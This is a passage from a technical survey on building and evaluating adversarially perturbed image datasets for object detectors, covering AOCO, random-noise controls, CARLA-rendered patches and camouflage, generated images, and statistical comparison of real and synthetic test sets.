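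Someone else should be able to rebuild the set from its records, which need to include:

- the list of images and the source of the annotations;
- the exact weights file of every surrogate, because Nguyen and colleagues note that frameworks supply different weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them;
- the attack's code version, loss, number of steps and step size;
- ε, with its norm and scale;
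- the random seed, since AFOG starts from random noise and DAG from a random reshuffling of classes;
- the input size, resizing method, padding and file format;
- the versions of the main software libraries, such as MMDetection 3.3.0 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

Calculations on a graphics processor can differ slightly between runs, even with the same seed. Publishing the images themselves, with a checksum for each file, removes this uncertainty.

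### AOCO

Chen and colleagues published Adversarial Objects in Context (AOCO) with RAD and described AOCO as the first adversarial dataset for object detection and instance segmentation (outlining each object pixel by pixel). AOCO has 10,000 images, two for each of the 5,000 photographs in the COCO 2017 validation set.

| | Detection images | Segmentation images |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,000 | 5,000 |
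| Surrogate | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN |
| Longer side, in pixels | 416 | 448 |
| Root-mean-square change, in grey levels | 6.469 | 6.606 |

The attack used RAD's usual ε of 16. For the detection images, the typical change of about 6.5 corresponds to a PSNR of about 32 decibels. Chen and colleagues call the changes "quite imperceptible", but they support this with example images and describe no test with human viewers.

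The mAP values on the detection images, averaged over IoU thresholds, match those given earlier for RAD. The next table adds the values at two fixed thresholds, first on the clean COCO images and then on the AOCO detection images.

| Detector | IoU 0.50 | IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 56.4 → 1.6 | 35.8 → 0.6 |
| SSD512 | 49.2 → 26.7 | 30.8 → 14.2 |
| RetinaNet | 58.1 → 27.6 | 40.6 → 16.5 |
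| Faster R-CNN | 62.0 → 29.1 | 44.6 → 17.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 63.8 → 34.5 | 46.3 → 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 60.7 → 29.9 | 46.3 → 19.9 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 64.1 → 34.3 | 50.0 → 23.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 66.0 → 37.4 | 51.2 → 24.6 |
| EfficientDet | 74.3 → 51.7 | 59.9 → 37.4 |

Every detector lost a larger share of its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.75 than at 0.50. Faster R-CNN lost 62 per cent at 0.75 and 53 per cent at 0.50. It must therefore have drawn less accurate boxes around some of the objects it still found.

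The segmentation images also strongly affected detectors that Chen and colleagues had not used as surrogates. The segmentation mAP of Cascade Mask R-CNN fell from 39.4 to 11.1, and that of Hybrid Task Cascade from 40.8 to 11.8.

AOCO's small images make these results harder to interpret. Most COCO photographs are 640 pixels on the longer side, so shrinking them to 416 removes detail before the perturbation is applied. Many of the tested detectors normally enlarge their input, but enlarging can't restore the lost detail.

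The EBAD and random-noise copies in Nguyen and colleagues' transfer tests are later fixed sets made from the same photographs.

### Why a random-noise copy belongs beside the attacked one

Any change to an image can lower mAP, so a copy with random noise shows how much of the drop would happen without an adversarial pattern, if the noise is about as strong as the attack and both copies go through the same processing.

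Chen and colleagues' control shows why the match matters. It combined resizing with noise stronger than AOCO's perturbation, and it reproduced 9.1 of the 23.7 points (38 per cent) that Faster R-CNN lost on AOCO.

It isn't clear how much of those 9.1 points came from the noise rather than the smaller images. Faster R-CNN lost 22 per cent of its mAP in this control. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, random noise of up to 10 grey levels cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a similar ResNeXt-101 backbone by only 5 per cent, apparently without shrinking the saved images. The noise and the IoU thresholds differed too, but the gap suggests that resizing caused much of the loss. Testing the detector on a clean copy that had only been resized would settle the question.

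Noise with the same L∞ norm as the attack may still be too weak. If an attack moves almost every value by the full 8 grey levels, its root-mean-square change is close to 8, while that of noise spread evenly between −8 and 8 is 4.6. Shuffling the perturbation's values, much as Xie and colleagues did in their control for DAG, produces noise that matches the attack on both measures before clipping. The shuffled version needs the same rounding and file format as the attacked one.

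For example, suppose a detector has an mAP of 58 on the original images, 56 on resized clean images, 53 on shuffled noise and 30 on attacked images. Resizing accounts for 2 points of the drop and noise for another 3. The remaining 23 points are due to the arrangement of the perturbation, which the attack computed.

### Fixed sets and regenerated attacks

Once a fixed perturbed set exists, testing another detector takes only one ordinary pass over the images, whereas regenerating the attack requires new perturbations for every detector. At OSFD's speed, doing this for nine detectors and 5,000 images would take about 550 hours.

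A fixed set also gives every detector the same images, so differences in the images can't explain differences in the scores. The set is useful for comparing two versions of the same detector, and scores on it directly measure transfer from the chosen surrogate. It can also reveal a change in software or weights, because an unchanged detector should always get the same score.

A fixed set of perturbed images can't show how robust a new detector is in the worst case. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the scores mainly reflected which detector the attacker used as the surrogate, the model the perturbations are computed on. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, Mask R-CNN scored 20.4 mAP and YOLOv3 scored 0.7. With Mask R-CNN as the surrogate, YOLOv3 scored 24.2 and Mask R-CNN scored 1.1.

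The same problem affects detectors that never served as surrogates. EfficientDet keeps 35.0 mAP on AOCO, but those perturbations were computed on a different model, and a white-box attack on EfficientDet could reduce its score much further. A high score on a fixed set is evidence that a detector resists that surrogate's perturbations, but only weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who knows the detector.

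Regenerated attacks come closer to the worst case, but only if the attack suits the detector. Even when EBAD was computed on DETR itself, it did far less damage to DETR than AFOG did. The strongest possible perturbation could still lower a detector's score further than any attack has so far.

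## Making perturbed sets from rendered scenes and generated images

Test images can also come from a renderer, which draws them from a description of a 3D scene, or from an image generator, a neural network that produces them from a text prompt or random numbers. Researchers can add a perturbation δ to the finished images as they would to photographs, with the same precautions about resizing and file formats. They can also change the scene or the generator's input before producing the image, and most published synthetic sets are made this way. These changes are usually large and visible, so scores on such sets don't measure robustness to perturbations with a small ε.

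### Boxes from a renderer

Most of the sets below come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. CARLA stores the position and size of every vehicle and pedestrian in the simulated town, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. However, these records include objects behind the camera or hidden by a building. *Car-STAGE* (Almutairi, LeBlanc and Kusari, 2025) describes how to turn them into boxes for one image.

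1. Discard objects beyond a chosen distance.
2. Find the eight corners of each remaining object's 3D box and project them onto the image. The rectangle around the projected corners is the 2D box.
3. Compare each corner's distance with the distance that a simulated depth camera records at the same pixel. If the recorded distance is smaller, something is in front of the corner.
4. Count the visible corners. An object with at least six is fully visible, one with four or five is partly hidden, and one with fewer is mostly hidden.

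The depth camera spreads each distance, in metres, over three colour channels:

distance = 1,000 × (R + 256G + 65,536B) / (256³ − 1)

A pixel with R = 0, G = 0 and B = 5 therefore means 19.5 metres. If a corner of a car 30 metres away projects onto that pixel, something closer is blocking it.

The corner count is only a rough guide to visibility. A car seen from straight ahead hides the rear corners of its own box, so it may count as partly hidden even when nothing is in front of it. A lamp post can cover much of a distant pedestrian without covering any corner of the pedestrian's box.

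Projected boxes can also be too loose. Suppose a car's visible outline fits in a box of 100 by 80 pixels, but the box around its projected 3D box measures 110 by 90. The IoU of the two is 0.81, so a detector that draws the tighter box passes COCO's thresholds up to 0.80 and fails the three strictest. If every object's box were this loose, a perfect detector would score 70 on COCO's average precision. CARLA's instance segmentation camera avoids this by marking which pixels belong to each object, so the outermost marked pixels give a tight box.

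Even accurate boxes may cover objects that no detector could reasonably find. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2024) warn in *CARLA-GEAR* that CARLA's labels are often too fine-grained and that other objects may block the labelled ones. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested a Faster R-CNN on 20 CARLA images, and it missed 303 objects before any attack, about 15 per image. Many of these were probably small or hidden, though the paper doesn't break them down. Labels on such objects lower the clean score, and they shrink the measured drop because an attack can't remove a detection that was never there. Setting a minimum size and visibility for labelled objects before the attack reduces the problem.

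### Boxes for generated images

An image generator keeps no list of objects, so the boxes have to come from somewhere else.

- Some generators accept a layout, such as "dog" with the coordinates of a box. The generator may not follow it exactly, and the dog may extend beyond the box or be missing.
- If the generator changes only the background of an annotated photograph, the original box still fits the object.
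- People can draw boxes on the finished images, as they do for photographs. This is slow, but it doesn't depend on any detector.
- Another detector can label the images.

*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) used 128-by-128-pixel car images from EG3D, a generator that can show the same object from several angles. The researchers fine-tuned the detector YOLOv5x, a large version of YOLOv5, on generated cars for 500 iterations and then used it to draw the boxes on later images. Any car that YOLOv5x missed would be missing from the annotations.

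If the labels come from the detector under test, the test is circular. Suppose an image set shows ten cars and the detector finds eight. Scored against its own output, it gets an AP of 1.00. A better detector that finds all ten gets two false positives, and if those two have its highest confidence scores, its AP is only 0.64. A perturbation that hides the two unlabelled cars from the better detector would raise its AP.

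Labels from a different detector reduce this problem, but related models may share mistakes. YOLOv5x labels could favour other versions of YOLOv5, for example. Checking a random sample by hand would show how many objects the labelling detector misses.

### Pixels, scenes and generator inputs

Let R(s) be the image that a renderer draws from scene description s, and let G(z, c) be the image that a generator produces from prompt c and latent variables z. The latent variables are numbers, usually random at first, that determine details the prompt doesn't specify.

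| What the attacker changes | Attacked image | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finished pixels | R(s) + δ or G(z, c) + δ | PGD, TOG or OSFD on the saved image |
| The scene | R(s′) | a car's paint, a poster, the sun, an object's position |
| The generator's input | G(z′, c′) | a different prompt, or altered latent variables |

Only a change to the finished pixels can stay within a small L∞ budget for the whole image. Repainting a grey car so that its pixel values go from 120 to 200 produces a change with an L∞ norm of 80, ten times a typical ε of 8. If the car covers 6,000 pixels of an 800 by 600 frame, nearly 99 per cent of the image stays the same, apart from any reflections. Moving the sun, by contrast, can change almost every pixel.

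*AD$^2$* (2026), for example, perturbs finished frames. It records images from three cameras on a simulated car in CARLA at 20 frames per second, then adds perturbations from three published attacks, Poltergeist, SNAL and ESIA. Each sample is a pair of consecutive three-camera frames, of which both, one or neither may be attacked. The training and test samples come from different routes. However, the set is for training and testing systems that recognise attacks, and the driving software it targets is not an object detector.

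The main CARLA sets for object detection change the scene instead. The tool by Liu and colleagues and CARLA-GEAR insert patches, the DCI set repaints cars, and PADetBench uses patches and textures on vehicles, people and traffic signs. They are useful for testing attacks on physical objects, but none is a rendered counterpart of AOCO.

### Rendering a patch instead of pasting it

In *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022) built a tool that runs CARLA from a configuration file. The file sets the town, weather, time of day, traffic, pedestrians and cameras. Cameras can stay still, ride on a vehicle or pedestrian, or move on their own, with optional rotation and jitter. The tool exports bounding boxes, class names, object outlines and the order of the frames.

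One of the paper's examples is a 300-frame recording of two pedestrians who walk past each other at 1.4 and 2 metres per second. A colour camera, a depth camera and an instance segmentation camera record from the same position. The configuration file also sets a random seed, so a researcher can repeat the scene in rain or fog by changing only the weather values. Liu and colleagues suggest sharing this file instead of a large archive of images. Recreating exactly the same images would probably also require the same version of CARLA.

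The tool's main benefit for attack research is the way it inserts patches. Liu and colleagues load the patch into CARLA as the texture of a surface, so the simulator applies the same light, shadow and reflections to it as to everything else. A patch pasted onto a finished image stays bright even if the pavement around it is in shadow. An earlier method, DAPRICOT, measures how the scene changes the colour of a green placeholder and corrects the patch before pasting it, but some artefacts remain visible.

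The paper gives demonstrations rather than benchmark scores, so it shows that models and defences can fail but not how often. In one demonstration, a texture from an attack called ShapeShifter made a model label a Tesla Model 3 as an orange. In another, a defence removed a patch by masking the static background, but this stopped working when the camera moved slightly.

Xu and colleagues measured how much rendering matters. CARLA's renderer doesn't provide gradients, so an attacker can't directly calculate how a change to a texture affects the detector's loss. Their solution combines CARLA with a much simpler renderer that only adjusts the patch for perspective:

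g(δ) = r(x + δ) + [c(x + δ) − r(x + δ)]

Here x is the patch's texture, c is CARLA's renderer and r is the simple one. The two r terms cancel, so g equals CARLA's real output and the loss is exact. To calculate the gradient, the attacker treats the bracket as a constant, which leaves only the gradient of r. This technique is called a straight-through estimator.

Suppose a perturbation adds 4 to a texture value of 120, and shade reduces brightness to 65 per cent. CARLA outputs 80.6, while the simple renderer outputs 124, so the constant is −43.4. Raising the texture value by another 2 would raise CARLA's output by 1.3. The gradient of r predicts a rise of 2, which is too large but in the right direction.

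The test used 20 street scenes, each with a rectangular surface showing city art. The target was a Faster R-CNN fine-tuned on CARLA images to detect vehicles and pedestrians. AP is measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the counts cover all 20 images.

| Patch | AP | Missed objects | False detections on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 44.81 | 303 | 10 |
| Unchanged city art | 43.29 | 306 | 15 |
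| City art, ε = 2 | 33.20 | 342 | 44 |
| City art, ε = 4 | 17.12 | 391 | 86 |
| City art, ε = 8 | 4.22 | 436 | 110 |
| No limit, without the straight-through estimator | 38.73 | 314 | 16 |
| No limit, with the straight-through estimator | 0.00 | 476 | 157 |

A change of at most 2 grey levels computed with CARLA's output in the loss did more damage than an unlimited change computed without it. This supports Liu and colleagues' warning that attacks which ignore the rendering process poorly predict what happens in the scene.

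Unlike other scene changes, these patches have a small L∞ budget, and Xu and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. But the budget applies to the texture, not the camera image, so in the shaded example above, a texture change of 8 would reach the camera as 5.2. The attack is also more restricted than a perturbation of the whole image, because pixels outside the patch stay almost the same.

Xu and colleagues leave robustness to changing surroundings for future work, so a patch computed for one scene may lose its effect when the camera or the light moves. They tested the attack on only 20 images, although the fall from 43.29 to 4.22 is too large to depend on a few of them.

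### Matched images with and without a patch

CARLA-GEAR, the dataset generator by Nesti and colleagues, varies the viewpoint around a patch by placing the camera car at random positions near it. It also adds random vehicles and pedestrians. Nine of its ten attack situations use billboards beside a road, and three of those nine have two billboards. The tenth places the patch on the back of a truck ahead of the camera.

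The attack has both a digital and a rendered stage.

1. Collect images of the situation with no patch.
2. Use the recorded positions of the camera and billboard to project a digital patch into each image, and optimise the patch by gradient ascent on the model's loss.
3. Load the finished patch into CARLA and render new test images.

Each situation comes with these images.

| Use | Images | On the billboard or truck |
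|---|---|---|
| Optimising the patch | 100 | nothing |
| Checking it during optimisation | 50 | nothing |
| Attacked test, one set per model | 50 | a patch computed for that model |
| Random test | 50 | a random patch |
| Clean test | 50 | nothing |

All the test sets for a situation use the same random seed, so they differ only in the patch. The random patch has the same purpose as shuffled noise in a photographic test set. A bright poster may distract a detector whatever its pattern, and comparing the random and attacked images separates this effect from that of the adversarial pattern.

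A full test of one detector uses 500 attacked images, 50 for each situation. Rendering and saving 50 images takes about eight minutes, excluding the time to optimise the patch. The patch measures 3.7 by 7.4 metres and has 150 by 300 pixels, so each pixel is about 2.5 centimetres wide on the billboard. A nearby camera can pick up pixels of this size, but they also make the pattern large and conspicuous. Nesti and colleagues did not limit how visible the pattern could be.

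They chose the settings after trying five types of weather at three billboards at different angles to the sun. With a random patch, the models usually did slightly worse at sunset than at noon. The weather made little difference to the attack, and the published sets all use clear noon light.

Nesti and colleagues tested two 2D object detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. The patches lowered mAP only slightly, even though the researchers say the effect was always present in the images. They conclude that mAP is a poor measure of this kind of attack.

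There are two likely reasons. First, a patch on a billboard mainly affects objects near it, while mAP covers the whole street. If an image has 20 labelled cars and the detector correctly finds 8, with no false positives, its AP is 0.40. Hiding one of the 8 lowers AP only to 0.35, even if it is the car directly ahead. Second, false boxes on the billboard may have little effect, because AP ignores those that score below the weakest correct detection. Reporting missed objects near the patch and false boxes on it would show the damage more clearly, as the error counts of Xu and colleagues do.

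### Camouflage on cars

A camouflage texture covers the attacked object, so it can affect the detector from many angles. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*, tested three such textures on a 3D model of an Audi E-Tron. They called their set Discrete and Continuous Instant-level (DCI).

CARLA draws the street, and a separate neural renderer draws the car. The neural renderer provides the gradients that CARLA doesn't. A mask then combines the two images:

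final image = background × (1 − mask) + car × mask

The researchers pass CARLA's position and environment settings to the neural renderer to make the car match its surroundings. This is still a form of pasting, so the car probably lacks details such as the shadow of a nearby tree.

The continuous part of the set has seven scenes, such as a traffic circle and a parking lot, in three combinations of weather and time of day. It has more than 2,000 positions and includes driver, drone and surveillance camera views. The discrete part samples CARLA's maps more widely, with 40 angles, 15 distances and more than 20,000 positions.

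These are the overall AP values for the class "car". The paper doesn't state the IoU threshold.

| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 65.37 | 73.39 | 56.81 |
| FCA | 56.80 | 68.44 | 47.21 |
| DAS | 57.39 | 65.66 | 50.49 |
| ASA | 41.59 | 65.68 | 44.76 |

Averaged over the three textures, YOLOv3 lost 13.4 points, Faster R-CNN 9.3 and YOLOv6 6.8. (The abstract gives 6.59 for YOLOv6, which doesn't match these values.) Zhang and colleagues describe ASA as about twice as effective as the other textures, with an average drop of 14.5 points. Much of the difference comes from YOLOv3, which lost 23.8 points with ASA. ASA and DAS lowered YOLOv6's score by the same amount.

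The results for individual scenes vary much more. In a left-turn scene at noon, all three textures made the car easier for both YOLO models to detect. YOLOv3's score rose from 42.15 with the original paint to between 55.76 and 69.58 with camouflage, and YOLOv6's rose from 67.42 to between 73.89 and 82.28. This may be because the original paint blended into the road and a strong pattern made the car stand out. The set has no car with a random or ordinary pattern, so it can't separate a texture's adversarial effect from its effect on contrast.

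The effect of weather and lighting varied by scene, although the paper also concludes that weather makes little difference within a scene. In one scene with a stationary observer, all three detectors scored at least 98 on the original paint in all three conditions. At the traffic circle, YOLOv3 scored 77.04 on a clear day and 39.02 on a clear night, and Faster R-CNN fell from 34.70 at noon to 6.71 at a wet sunset. An average over scenes can therefore hide large effects of lighting, even before an attack.

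Tests of camouflage should also include conditions that were not used to design the texture. *RAUCA* (2024) optimised a texture in 16 types of weather, with 20 random locations for each, then tested it at other locations in the same weather and, separately, in 16 new types of weather, including a rainy night and a dust storm. A texture that works in the first test but fails in the second is too closely adapted to the weather used to create it. The researchers also printed the texture and photographed it on 1:12 scale models.

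### Many attacks on the same scenes

Attack papers often use different cars, views and lighting, so their results are hard to compare. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, rendered 20 published attacks in identical CARLA scenes for their main tests. Eight of the attacks target vehicles and twelve target people. For each attack, they made

3 objects × 10 weather conditions × 2 camera heights × 8 directions × 5 distances × 3 locations = 7,200 images

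They made clean and random-noise copies of the scenes as controls, one of each for vehicles and for people. This brings the total to 24 sets, or about 173,000 images if the sets are all the same size.

All 48 detectors ran on each of the 24 sets, in one overall test and six smaller tests that vary a factor such as weather or distance, giving 24 × 48 × 7 = 8,064 test groups. Four sets of traffic signs add 4 × 48 = 192 more, bringing the totals to 8,256 groups and 23 attacks. The first version of *PADetBench* had 20 attacks and 8,064 groups, so both pairs of numbers appear in the literature.

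The main measure is average recall (mAR50), the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. The paper describes 0.5 as a confidence threshold, but in this kind of score it normally refers to IoU. The attack success rate is the relative loss of recall:

success rate = 1 − recall under attack / recall on clean images

An attack that lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.24 has a success rate of 70 per cent, while one that raises it from 0.80 to 0.84 has a success rate of −5 per cent. Some attacks on person detectors in the first version of the benchmark also had negative rates, so the YOLO results in the DCI left-turn scene are not unique.

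Lian and colleagues prefer recall to mAP because recall directly measures missed objects. It suits attacks meant to hide objects, but it ignores false detections, so a patch that leaves a car detected and adds five false cars around it has a success rate of zero.

The attacks reduced average recall by up to 50 per cent for vehicles and by less than 20 per cent for people. The strongest vehicle camouflage, ACTIVE, had success rates above 70 per cent against some detectors, while other vehicle attacks stayed below 20 per cent. Most attacks on people also stayed below 20 per cent. The most effective of the attacks on people was AdvTexture, a clothing pattern.

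According to Lian and colleagues, this is probably because the stronger vehicle attacks optimise a texture over the object's 3D surface. Attacks on people mostly use flat patches, which work from fewer angles. The 7,200 images include eight viewing directions, so a patch on a person's chest may be out of sight in several of them.

EfficientNet, RTMDet, the newer YOLO models and the transformer-based DDQ were among the most robust detectors. Detectors with high accuracy on clean images were not always robust.

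Like scores on any fixed set, these rankings don't show how well a detector would resist an attack computed for it. The researchers took finished patches and textures from earlier attack papers and did not recompute them for the 48 detectors. Many of those attacks were designed for older models, and Lian and colleagues suggest that attacks haven't kept up with newer detectors. Some of the textures weren't designed for ordinary object detection. 3D²Fool and POOPatch, for example, target depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance to each point.

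The benchmark is stronger evidence that test conditions matter. In the smaller tests, changing the weather, distance or viewing angle easily changed an attack's success, and success rates differed from those in the original papers, probably because of both newer detectors and a wider range of views.

### Adding small perturbations to rendered images

A researcher can make a rendered counterpart of AOCO from the same scenes without changing the textures. They would render the clean frames, filter the labels by size and visibility, and compute δ on the finished images with an attack such as OSFD.

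Rendering allows control over a scene that photographs can't give. With a fixed seed, the same cars can appear at noon, at night and in fog, and the attack can use the same ε each time. Suppose a detector's mAP falls from 60 to 30 at noon and from 40 to 10 at night. Both drops are 30 points, but the detector keeps half its mAP at noon and only a quarter at night. Since the objects and camera positions are the same, the difference must come from the lighting and the perturbations computed for it.

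For a perturbation of the whole image, shuffling each δ and adding it to the finished frame gives a more closely matched noise control than random noise on a car's texture, as in PADetBench. Texture noise isn't suitable here because the renderer shades it and leaves the background clean.

### Changing a generator's input

With a generator, an attacker who has access to both networks can pass the gradient of the detection loss back through the detector and then through the generator:

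z ← z + α · ∇_z L(G(z, c), θ, y)

An attack on a generated image can change the generator's latent variables, z, instead of the pixels. Limiting the change to z doesn't limit the change to any one pixel, because a small step in z may alter the shape of a dog or the colour of the whole background. The image can still look natural, so the attack tests how well a detector handles unusual content rather than faint noise.

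The main difficulty is keeping the annotations correct. If the new latent variables move a dog sideways by half its width, the old box no longer fits it. A detector that finds the dog in its new position is then scored as having a false positive and a missed object, although it made no mistake. If the dog disappears, the detector is right not to report it. The boxes therefore need checking after the attack, since the original labels remain valid only if the object stays where it was.

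ObjectCompose avoids most of this problem by keeping a real object and changing only its background, so the object's original box remains valid. It creates the new background with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. The objects in its COCO-DC images come from COCO photographs. In the adversarial version, the attacker looks for backgrounds that cause errors.

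The new background can still introduce labelling errors. If the diffusion model adds a second dog, detecting it counts as a false positive unless someone adds a box for it. A fair comparison also needs backgrounds generated without the adversarial step, just as a perturbed photographic set needs a random-noise copy.

Camouflage made with a diffusion model changes the object and keeps the background. The original bounding box still fits if the edit preserves the object's outline, but people have to check that the object is still recognisable, because a car edited to look like a bush is no longer a fair test of car detection.

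The images in the NDDA set come from diffusion models and show stop signs without their defining features, such as the red colour, the octagonal shape or the word "STOP". Detectors still report stop signs in them, and such a detection can itself be a mistake. The images are not made by adding a perturbation δ to an original image x, so neither ε nor a drop in mAP applies. The natural measure is how often a detector reports a stop sign.

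That measure depends on human judgement. If a detector reports stop signs in 60 of 100 images and people see no stop sign in any of them, all 60 reports are false. But a sign that has lost only its red colour may still look like a stop sign to most people, and then the detector is right to report it. Each image therefore needs a label for what people recognise in it, which may differ from what the prompt described.

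## Comparing original and synthetic sets under the same attack

A detector that loses half its AP on attacked CARLA frames may lose more or less than half on attacked photographs of real streets, so a researcher has to run the same attack on both kinds of image. This requires four sets: clean and perturbed photographs, and clean and perturbed synthetic images. Adding a random-noise copy of each clean set as a control brings the total to six.

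### Points or percentages

The scores in this example are invented. They are AP values at an IoU threshold of 0.5, all for the same detector.

| Images | Clean | Random noise | Attacked | Loss in points | Loss in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50 | 47 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Synthetic images | 70 | 60 | 35 | 35 | 50 |

The attack lowers AP by more points on the synthetic images but by a larger percentage on the photographs. Which set looks more vulnerable depends on the measure, so comparisons need to specify whether the drop is absolute or relative.

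The loss in points is smaller when a set includes labels that no detector could match. Suppose a fifth of the labelled cars in a rendered set are hidden behind buildings, and AP on the visible cars falls from 60 to 30. With the hidden cars included, both scores shrink by a fifth, to 48 and 24. The loss drops from 30 points to 24, but the proportional loss is still 50 per cent. Proportional loss, however, means little when the clean score is very low, since a fall from 4 to 2 is also a loss of 50 per cent. Publishing the clean and attacked scores lets readers calculate both measures.

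Subtracting the effect of noise, measured on the noise copies, can again change which set loses more. Noise alone lowers the score by 3 points on the photographs and 10 on the synthetic images, so the adversarial pattern accounts for the remaining 27 and 25 points. After this subtraction, the photographs lose more on both measures.

### What has to match

In *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023) compared driving photographs from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset with frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They ran no attacks, but they had to solve most of the problems of matching a real set to a synthetic one.

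The photographs were labeled with 10 classes and the game frames with 32, so the researchers merged them into five: person, cycle, car, bus and truck. They counted vans as cars and trailers as trucks. The game frames also had labels for the camera car's hood, which the photographs did not, and for people too far away or too well hidden inside vehicles to see. The researchers removed the hood labels and every bounding box smaller than 100 square pixels from the game frames.

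Object sizes have to match at the detector's input, not in the original files. The average box is about 120 by 105 pixels in the photographs and 140 by 120 in the game frames, but the photographs are 1,280 pixels wide and the game frames 1,920. At the 416-pixel input width used by Ljungqvist and colleagues, the average object is 39 pixels wide in a photograph and 30 in a game frame. In the transfer tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks usually harmed detection of small objects more than large ones, so this difference alone could make the game frames look easier to attack. Reporting AP separately for each size group at the input reduces the problem.

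Resizing can also weaken the perturbation more in one set than in the other. Suppose an attacker adds independent changes to the pixels of the full-size images, with a root mean square of 8 grey levels. Shrinking a photograph to 416 pixels merges about 9 pixels into one and reduces the typical change to 2.6. Shrinking a game frame merges about 21 and reduces it to 1.7, so the detector receives a weaker perturbation from the game frames even though both sets had the same budget at full size. It is safer to resize both sets to the same size first, then compute and measure the perturbations at that size.

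The attack should also use the same loss, number of steps, step size and surrogate on both sets. The sets should have the same number of objects per image, which matters for attacks such as EBAD that relabel one object at a time. The share of images with no objects also matters, because a detector can only produce false positives on them.

A perturbation with the same budget ε may be more visible on smooth rendered surfaces, so a comparison should report SSIM or LPIPS values for both sets along with ε.

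### Error bars from paired images

AP describes a whole set, so a researcher can't calculate its uncertainty by averaging scores for single images. Resampling the images, a method called the bootstrap, gives an error bar instead. For 1,000 photographs, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 photographs at random, putting each one back after it is drawn. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
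2. Calculate clean AP and attacked AP on this same draw, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat the first two steps about 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the losses form the error bar.

The synthetic set gets the same treatment. Using the same images for both scores matters because a draw with many difficult photographs tends to lower clean and attacked AP together, and much of that variation cancels in the subtraction. If the two scores have standard errors s_c and s_a and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the loss is

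s = √(s_c² + s_a² − 2ρ · s_c · s_a)

Suppose every score in the invented example has a standard error of 2 points, and the correlation between each set's clean and attacked scores is 0.8. Each loss then has a standard error of 1.26. The difference between the two losses, 5 points, has a standard error of 1.8 and a 95 per cent interval from about 1.5 to 8.5. If the researcher had attacked different images from those used for the clean scores, the correlation would be 0 and the interval would run from about −3 to 13, so the researcher could not tell which set lost more points.

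Some synthetic images are counterparts of particular photographs. VKITTI, for example, is a rendered version of the KITTI driving dataset, though it contains no people. With such sets, the researcher should draw each photograph together with its counterpart. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the researcher should draw whole videos instead of frames.

These error bars cover only the variation from the choice of images. Retraining the same detector from a different random start can also change the result. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) compares real and synthetic training images for a Faster R-CNN that detects pallets, and some of the gains from adding synthetic images were no larger than the variation between training runs.

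### The gap before any attack

Detectors trained on synthetic images usually do worse on photographs, a loss known as the synthetic-to-real gap. In *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, Benkedadra, Saoudi and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with YOLOv11n, a small, recent version of YOLO. They trained it separately on 3,000 photographs of construction sites, 3,000 images rendered in the Unity game engine and 3,000 images from a diffusion model, then tested it on 300 other photographs.

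| Training images | mAP at IoU 0.5 | Loss in points | Loss in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 55.0 | – | – |
| Diffusion images | 38.5 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Unity renders | 4.5 | 50.6 | 92 |

The "−50%" Unity loss in the paper's abstract is in points. The diffusion images had an advantage because the model created each one from the outlines in a training photograph, which kept the layout realistic.

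Replacing a tenth of the photographs with Unity renders raised mAP to 62.7, but replacing a quarter lowered it to 40.8. Part of that difference may be due to chance, since there were 300 test images and one score is listed for each mixture. In the pallet study, too, synthetic images alone could not replace real ones.

The gap differs between the two directions. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) trained three detectors on aerial photographs from New Zealand and three on rendered cars placed over satellite images. They drew the training renders with PyTorch3D, a simple renderer that provides gradients. They also made a more realistic test set with Blender, which simulates how light behaves but provides no gradients. These are the AP values for locating the centres of small vehicles.

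| Detector | Trained on | Photographs | PyTorch3D | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Photographs | 93.5 | 94.8 | 91.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Photographs | 80.3 | 93.3 | 81.7 |
| YOLOv5 | Photographs | 96.2 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| RetinaNet | PyTorch3D | 49.1 | 99.9 | 79.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | PyTorch3D | 59.2 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| YOLOv5 | PyTorch3D | 63.5 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Detectors trained on photographs did about as well or better on the PyTorch3D images, but those trained on PyTorch3D images scored 36 to 51 points lower on photographs. A high clean score on renders may therefore mean only that the renders are easy.

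Several differences could produce such a gap and also distort a comparison under attack. Synthetic scenes often have cleaner backgrounds, with fewer objects that a detector could mistake for a target. Backgrounds can't be the whole explanation here, because the renders used real aerial and satellite images behind the cars. The share of empty images may also contribute. More than 90 per cent of the aerial photographs and Blender images contain no vehicle, while the PyTorch3D scenes described in the paper have between one and five. Faster R-CNN trained on photographs scored about 80 on both of the mostly empty sets and 93 on the PyTorch3D set.

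Texture differs as well. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review of how detectors cope with unfamiliar images, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that synthetic images vary less in fine detail than photographs do. Adversarial perturbations often consist of fine detail, so they might stand out more to a detector in a smooth render. The random-noise copies would help check this.

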